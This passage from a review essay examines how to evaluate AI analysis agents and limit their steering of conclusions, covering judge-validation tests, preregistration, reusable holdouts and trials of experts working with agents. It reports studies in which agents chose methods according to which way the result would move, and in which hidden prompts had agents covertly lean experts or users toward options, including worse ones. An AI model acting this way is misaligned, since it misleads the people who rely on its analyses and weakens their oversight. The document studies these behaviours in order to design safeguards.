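An allowance of 0.2 is generous, because a model could win, given enough items, even if it did at least as well as the expert on 70% of items and the expert did at least as well as the model on 85%. Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the answers are categories, such as pass and fail, the ideal model under this test always gives the majority's answer. That is a drawback for reviewing analyses. Only one expert in three may notice that a football analysis controls for goals scored, and a model that also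 noticed would then score worse than one that didn't.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extended the idea to cases where different people rate different items, as journal reviewers do. Their test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures agreement within the panel before (Rₕ) and after (Rₘ) using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. The model passes if the data show with 95% confidence that

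Rₘ − Rₕ + 0.1 × (1 − Rₕ) > 0

In other words, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56.

Across 20 datasets, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Results varied greatly by task. Every model tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness. On an image dataset with known answers, eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test can therefore identify good graders when experts share a clear standard.

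A test that compares a model with human reviewers is unreliable when the reviewers rarely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The human reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment would probably fall short of that threshold, since the published figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.06. A pass would therefore mean very little, and the evaluator would first have to find out why the reviewers disagree.

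### When a grader would accept more than one rating

Some disagreement arises only because graders must pick one answer. Suppose a rubric asks whether an analysis "deals adequately with clustering", and a human and a model both rate yes and no as reasonable answers. If the human answers no when in doubt and the model answers yes, they are recorded as disagreeing even though they made the same judgment.

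Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people interpret an item, lapses of attention, and the effect of having to choose a single option. They prove that forced choices alone do not generally reveal which options the raters would have accepted, even if nobody makes mistakes. Their remedy is a response set, in which each rater marks every option they consider reasonable. There are then four ways to compare a model with people:

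- A hard label is the option that most people chose, and the evaluator counts matches.
- A soft label is the share of people who chose each option, and the evaluator measures the distance between the two distributions.
- A hard response set contains every option that enough people would accept, and the model is right if its answer is in the set.
- A soft response set gives the share of people who would accept each option. These shares can add up to more than 1, and the evaluator can use the squared error.

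These measures can rank model graders in opposite orders. Guerdan and colleagues showed this with five older models that rated online comments for toxicity. Human raters could choose "not toxic or hard to say", and it is unknown how many raters who chose this would also have accepted "toxic". If none would, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decisions as people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would, the figures were 55% and 84%. Sonnet 3.5 matched the hard labels best in both cases, because the forced choices were the same.

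The 30% is an assumption, since nobody had asked the raters. But the problem extends beyond one dataset. Across the 11 rating tasks and nine models in the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the usual method selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

For a rubric on data analysis, the easiest fix is to add an "either answer is reasonable" option and tell graders when to use it. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a form with such an option was as useful as three on a form without it.

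### Matching the metric to the cause

A low agreement figure doesn't explain itself. The evaluator can learn more by showing graders each other's reasons and asking them to judge again:

| Why graders differ | What happens when they see each other's reasons | Suitable scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Error: one of them overlooked something | That grader changes the rating | Correct the label, then report missed faults and false alarms separately |
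| Ambiguity: the item has several reasonable readings | Both graders accept both ratings | Reword the item, or use response sets |
| Disagreement about method | Each understands the other's reason and still rejects it | Soft labels with a proper scoring rule |
| Different values | They agree on the facts but set the pass mark differently | A separate score for each group |

The dispute over controlling for a football player's league began over a possible error and ended as a disagreement about method. Graders' values also affect how much evidence they require. A reviewer who thinks a false accusation of racism against referees does more harm than a missed bias will demand stronger evidence than one who thinks the opposite. Averaging their standards produces one that neither holds, and it can hide the smaller group's view. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group because,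 in their simulations, a model that followed the minority's view rarely passed when the majority dominated the panel.

Soft labels are unsuitable for scoring errors. If three of ten reviewers miss that an analysis counted some rows twice, a label of 0.3 in favour of the analysis rewards an agent for predicting the reviewers' carelessness. Treating a dispute about method as an error is the opposite mistake, because it scores one side's view as the correct answer.

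Disagreement among model graders is weak evidence for any of these causes. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had models from seven companies score 1,946 earnings calls, in which managers answer analysts' questions, on 13 measures such as sentiment and clarity. Only 34% of the variation in scores reflected agreement among the models about how the calls differed. Calls that divided the models did not later divide financial analysts or investors, which suggests that the disagreement came from differences between the models rather than ambiguity in the calls. The models agreed least on a measure with an explicit counting rule, so a more precise rubric will not necessarily help.

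Averaging the seven models' scores made rankings stable enough, by a conventional standard, on ten of the 13 measures, but made score levels stable enough on only five. A panel of model graders is therefore more reliable for ranking agents than for judging whether an agent meets a fixed pass mark. Even the rankings may reflect a bias that the models share. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same criticism about six times as often as two human reviewers did, so adding models to a panel brings in fewer new views than adding people.

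## Rules, records and human checks that limit steering

Grading can reveal steering only after the agent has finished. A client can also try to prevent it by making some decisions before anyone sees a result, keeping records that outsiders can check, and having a second agent or a human expert make the judgements. The evidence for these measures varies a lot and is least encouraging for using a human expert.

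### Deciding before the results are in

For the football question, a client could fix three things in advance:

- the estimand, such as the difference in red-card risk between dark- and light-skinned players in the same position
- the main specification, including the type of regression, the covariates, the treatment of missing ratings and the standard errors
- the rule for the verdict, such as "supported" if the whole 95% interval lies above zero, "not supported" if it lies below the smallest difference that would matter, and "inconclusive" otherwise

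Fixing the estimand does not prevent steering on its own. Bertran and colleagues fixed it in all their experiments, and large gaps between the personas' verdicts remained, because an agent told to find support can still choose the covariates, the model and the standard errors.

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether more precise instructions reduce default leans. Four agents without personas received 20,000 artificial health records and had to say whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The data stayed the same, but Yang labelled the exposure alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". When asked separately, all four models had rated alcohol the most likely cause and vaccination the least likely.

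Yang built a harmful effect into the data. An agent recovers this effect by controlling for what was known about patients before the exposure. If the agent also controls for later clinic visits and medication, the estimated effect shrinks. Claude Opus 4.8 chose a statistical model with these later variables in 6% of its runs when the exposure was alcohol and 66% when it was vaccination.

Opus might have believed that the two exposures work differently, so Yang also built data with no real effect, in which controlling for the later variables creates a false one. On these data, Opus avoided those variables under both labels. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 chose them in 12% and 20% of their alcohol runs, respectively, and in none of their vaccination runs. The choice seems to have depended on which way it would move the result.

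Yang then gave GLM-5.2 two clearer versions of the task with the harmful effect:

| Instructions | Runs that found harm from vaccination | Runs that found harm from alcohol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 points |
| Estimand named as the total effect | 28% | 100% | 72 points |
| Later variables also labelled "post-exposure" | 46% | 100% | 54 points |

More than half of the gap remained after both clarifications. If each percentage comes from 50 runs, as in Yang's main experiment, the first rise of 16 points has a margin of error of about ±15, so the benefit of naming only the estimand is uncertain. The two clarifications together clearly helped. Yang did not test a fixed list of control variables, which would have closed this route completely.

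The evidence for fixing the main specification is indirect. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposed beliefs diverged only after seeing some results. A binding plan written before then would have prevented this, although an agent could still have favoured one conclusion when writing the plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts in the throat cancer task did not depend on the label, and Yang's reading of its reasoning suggests that it often stuck to one analytical rule regardless of interim results.

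A program should apply the rule for the verdict, because a rule that the agent enforces on itself offers little protection. When Alizadeh and colleagues ordered Claude Code to select support, it mostly stopped applying its own rules.

Fixed plans have drawbacks too. A client who hopes for an effect can write a plan that favours finding one, and two careful planners will still write different plans. A plan may also not fit the data, for instance if its author did not know that some players had no photograph. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent depart from the plan if it gives a reason and also reports the planned result. Netflix has released a workflow that could work this way. According to InfoQ's *Netflix Open-Sources Agentic Workflow for Causal Inference* (2026), a person supplies the analysis plan, and the agent carries it out in a loop of work and criticism. Netflix's aim was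 to save labour, though, and the workflow is not evidence that this approach reduces steering.

### Preregistration when the data already exist

A registered plan is credible only if its author had not seen the results before registering it. When the dataset already exists, an agent can run a hundred analyses in an afternoon, and its user can then register the best one.

One remedy is to withhold the data until the agent has submitted its plan. But the agent then has little chance to notice outliers, as with GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. An evaluator could reduce this problem by giving the agent artificial data with the same columns and similar quirks, then running the finished code on the real data.

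Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose using a model that has not yet been released, so that researchers cannot tune their prompts to it. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it along with a list of the kinds of future model that qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released after registration.

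Thomas and colleagues tested this on studies in which a language model labels text and the researcher counts the labels. In one task, models had to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, when there should have been none. In the other, they compared people's food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, where the right answer was an even split. The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a configuration produced a false finding on one model, it failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also registered their own experiment, in which six of the seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model failed to do so on the first new one, Grok 4.20.

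Chance may explain part of the figure for the diaries. A configuration counted as a successful hack if at least 53% of its answers on 100 pairs favoured the second day. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so the next model would appear to block about 69% of the hacks that had succeeded only by chance. The reviews give better evidence, because a careful model should have flagged none of them.

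For AI analysts, this method would mainly stop a user from trying many prompts and keeping the one that gave the result they wanted. It would do little against an explicit instruction to find support for a conclusion, since the confirmation-seeking personas shifted the verdicts of all four models that Bertran and colleagues tested. The registration should also state how many runs will count, so that the user can't run the new model five times and publish only the most favorable run.

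### The reusable holdout

Researchers often guard against false findings by setting aside part of the data, called a holdout, and checking the final result on it. This works for a single check, but if an agent checks a hundred ideas on the same holdout and keeps those that pass, it starts to fit chance patterns in the holdout too. Bertran and colleagues point out that repeated interaction with a dataset can have this effect even when each step looks sound.

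Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a solution in *The reusable holdout*. Their method applies to any quantity that is an average over records, and works as follows:

1. The evaluator splits the records at random into a training set, which the agent can use freely, and a holdout on a server that the agent cannot read.
2. The agent finds something interesting in the training set, where its average is a, and submits it to the server.
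3. The server calculates the same average in the holdout, h, and checks whether the difference |a − h| exceeds a threshold T plus a small random number.
4. If it doesn't, the server returns a. The agent learns only that its result roughly holds up.
5. If it does, the server returns h plus some random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
6. When the budget runs out, the server stops answering.

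Suppose T is 0.04 and the agent finds a correlation of 0.10 in the training set. If the correlation in the holdout is 0.08, the server will most likely return 0.10 and leave the budget unchanged. If the holdout correlation is 0.02, the server will most likely return something like 0.03 and reduce the budget by one.

The noise keeps any one record in the holdout from having much influence on the answers, so the agent's later choices cannot depend closely on the holdout's peculiarities. Questions whose answers hold up don't count toward the limit, so the agent can ask very many of them. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number that count toward the limit.

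The holdout check protects against only one kind of steering. In the immigration data, stocks and flows of immigrants tend to give opposite results because they measure different things, and that difference would mostly appear in the holdout too. An agent with a pro-immigration persona could choose flows, an agent with the opposite persona could choose stocks, and the server would confirm both results.

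The split also has to match the structure of the data. If the evaluator splits the respondents to the immigration surveys at random, both halves will contain the same countries and years, and the same accidental patterns. Splitting by country and year avoids this but leaves only about 53 country-year combinations in each half, too few to check small effects once the reusable holdout adds noise. This method therefore suits large datasets with many independent records, such as individual customers or patients.

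### What logs and prompts can reveal

The automatic log that an auditor relies on should include the prompt and cover every specification and every session, including abandoned ones. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose prompts in full, "on par with code and data", and to report a range of specifications alongside them. For example, the report from their strong confirmation-seeking persona was supposed to hide the nature of the exercise, but anyone who read the prompt would have recognized it. With the prompt, a reader can also delete the leading sentence, run the agent again and see whether the verdict changes.

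The disclosure has to include the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions that a company or developer gives an agent and that users normally don't see. Even the system prompt would not reveal a model's default bias. Yang's prompts did not call for any particular conclusion, and a reader would have found nothing wrong with the vaccination prompt. Only the comparison with identical data on alcohol exposed the problem. Disclosure therefore works best for detecting steering through orders and stated beliefs, and it needs to be supplemented with experiments that change the labels or data.

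### Separating the proposer from the judge

An agent that both chooses an analysis and judges whether the choice was sound can adjust its standards to fit the result. Using separate agents prevents this if the judge decides first. In Gao and Xiao's framework, for example, one agent rated the options before any other agent had computed an alternative estimate. A judge that reviews analyses after they have been run, like the auditor in the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, can reject faulty runs but has to choose among existing results.

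A separate judge helps less if it shares the analyst's bias. In Yang's experiment, models from four companies ranked alcohol, X and vaccination in the same order, so a judge from another company might well find the same result suspicious. Hiding the topic from the judge could help. The agent that picks the covariates needs to know that the exposure is a vaccine, but the judge can decide whether an interval counts as support without knowing this. Yang's agents usually gave intermediate results when the exposure was just "X", which suggests that hiding labels reduces the influence of prior beliefs, although nobody has tested splitting the work this way.

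### Experts who work with a leaning agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial that tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

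Each participant worked with Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *现实版“思想钢印”！*, lists the four decisions that the participants had to make on the way:

- whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost
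- whether to compare the change in farms before and after they joined, or to compare farms directly with statistical adjustments
- whether to estimate the effect for the farms that had joined or for all members
- whether to weight all farms equally or give large ones more weight

Each choice was between two defensible options and could move the estimate by several percentage points. The participants then recommended expanding the service, ending it or taking a middle course, such as a one-year trial.

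Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each of the four decisions and the recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

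The participants went with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Put another way, 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four such estimates:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
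| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommendation at odds with the participant's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after already taking a side | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The agent's direct influence on the recommendation is uncertain. But in an exploratory analysis, the way it leaned on the four earlier decisions was alone enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This is because the earlier decisions determined whether the estimate cleared the board's threshold, so participants who faithfully followed their own estimate were often also following the agent.

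Participants could reasonably follow the agent because both options were defensible. An expert with no strong view loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion, and some of the 86% probably reflects this indifference. The more informative group is the participants who had already taken a side, about 60% of whom switched when the agent disagreed, according to 新智元. Switching can be a reasonable response to a good argument, but a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for, so the final choice is weak evidence of which option suited the cooperative better.

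The experts therefore failed as an independent check, even if none of them made an error. If 50 analysts use agents that all lean the same way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the agreement of 50 people who worked alone. The trial cannot show how much weaker, because every agent leaned one way or another and no experts were randomly assigned to work with a neutral agent or without an agent.

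Afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This doesn't prove they were dishonest or even confused, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately and people rarely credit a colleague for each argument. But a reader cannot tell from an expert's stated reasons how much the agent contributed, so the record of the expert's conversation with the agent is a better source.

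The trial was small, the cooperative was fictional and the task took about an hour, so experts might resist more when their reputation is at stake. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration doesn't matter much for an effect as large as 72 points, but the two borderline estimates deserve more caution.

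Using the agent may have had benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI (three of 50) and 55% of those done without it (six of 11). The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. Participants were not randomised, and the 11 people in the group without AI had chosen not to use it. It is still quite possible that the agent made the analyses both sounder and more dependent on its lean.

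The researchers suggest that agents should either present the best case for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first looks like a weak safeguard, because so many participants in the trial gave up a view they had already expressed. It would at least leave a record of the change.

People also follow an agent toward options that are not defensible. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers raised preference for that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and most participants still called them helpful. The decisions were everyday ones, such as which fitness tracker to buy, so trained analysts may do better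 at rejecting bad methods.

Some evidence suggests that expertise helps with outright errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and the experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. These checks are meant to find faults, but the agent's work in the farming trial had none to find.

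### 103 teams with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, studied a different task, checking published social science. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a paper, find errors in its code and propose two robustness checks. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code.

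| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The events took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is weak evidence about current agents. Gao and Xiao's agents have since reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers they were given. The comparison between the first two columns may be more relevant today, because it concerns what people do when they have help. Teams with ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it but found fewer than half as many major errors (p = 0.006), so an evaluator who measured only reproduction would have concluded that the assistance was harmless.

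Brodeur and colleagues cannot say for certain why this happened. The assisted teams may have read the code less closely or spent their time on the minor problems that ChatGPT pointed out. A better model might find the major errors itself, or it might make people check even less. Repeating the trial with current agents would help settle this.

### Testing the person and the agent together

The agent in the farming trial would probably have passed most tests if tested alone. It took defensible positions and had instructions to argue honestly, so neither an audit nor a check against a list of acceptable options would have found much wrong. The experts had also passed a test of causal inference. The problem appeared only when the experts worked with the agent and someone varied the agent's lean.

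A simple model shows how much of a lean reaches the final report. Let a be the probability that the agent favours option A, and f the probability that the expert follows the agent, whichever option it favours. The expert then chooses A with probability

af + (1 − a)(1 − f)

If a different prompt or model changes a from a₁ to a₂, the probability that the expert chooses A changes by

(a₂ − a₁)(2f − 1)

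Suppose an agent favours A in 50% of runs with a neutral prompt and 90% with a hopeful one. If the expert ignored the agent, f would be 0.5 and none of the 40-point difference would reach the report. With f = 0.86, as in the trial, 29 of the 40 points would reach it, so the expert would remove only 28% of the difference.

Testing an agent alone can also underestimate how well it performs with human help. In 2024, ChatGPT with almost no human oversight reproduced far fewer results than teams of people who used it freely. But a person can correct an agent's visible mistakes and still pass on its preferences when nothing looks wrong.

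Many of the checks people want do little against a lean. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, recommends that anyone who delegates a data analysis should understand which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. An analysis from the farming trial could meet all three conditions and still depend on a coin flip. Robustness checks may not be independent, because the agent that suggested the main analysis may also be choosing the tests of it. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), which reports a randomised trial of Claude Code among social scientists, found that 39% of those with free access used AI for robustness checks, compared with 28% of the control group.

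Evaluators of the expert and agent together should record the expert's view before the agent gives its own, then randomly assign an agent that leans one way, one that leans the other way, a neutral one, or none. They can separately measure how often experts change their minds, how many planted errors they catch, and whether the final report mentions the options they rejected. With 50 experts and four decisions each, the margin of error on a difference in f between two agents would be about ±8 percentage points, or somewhat more if the same people tend to follow the agent every time.
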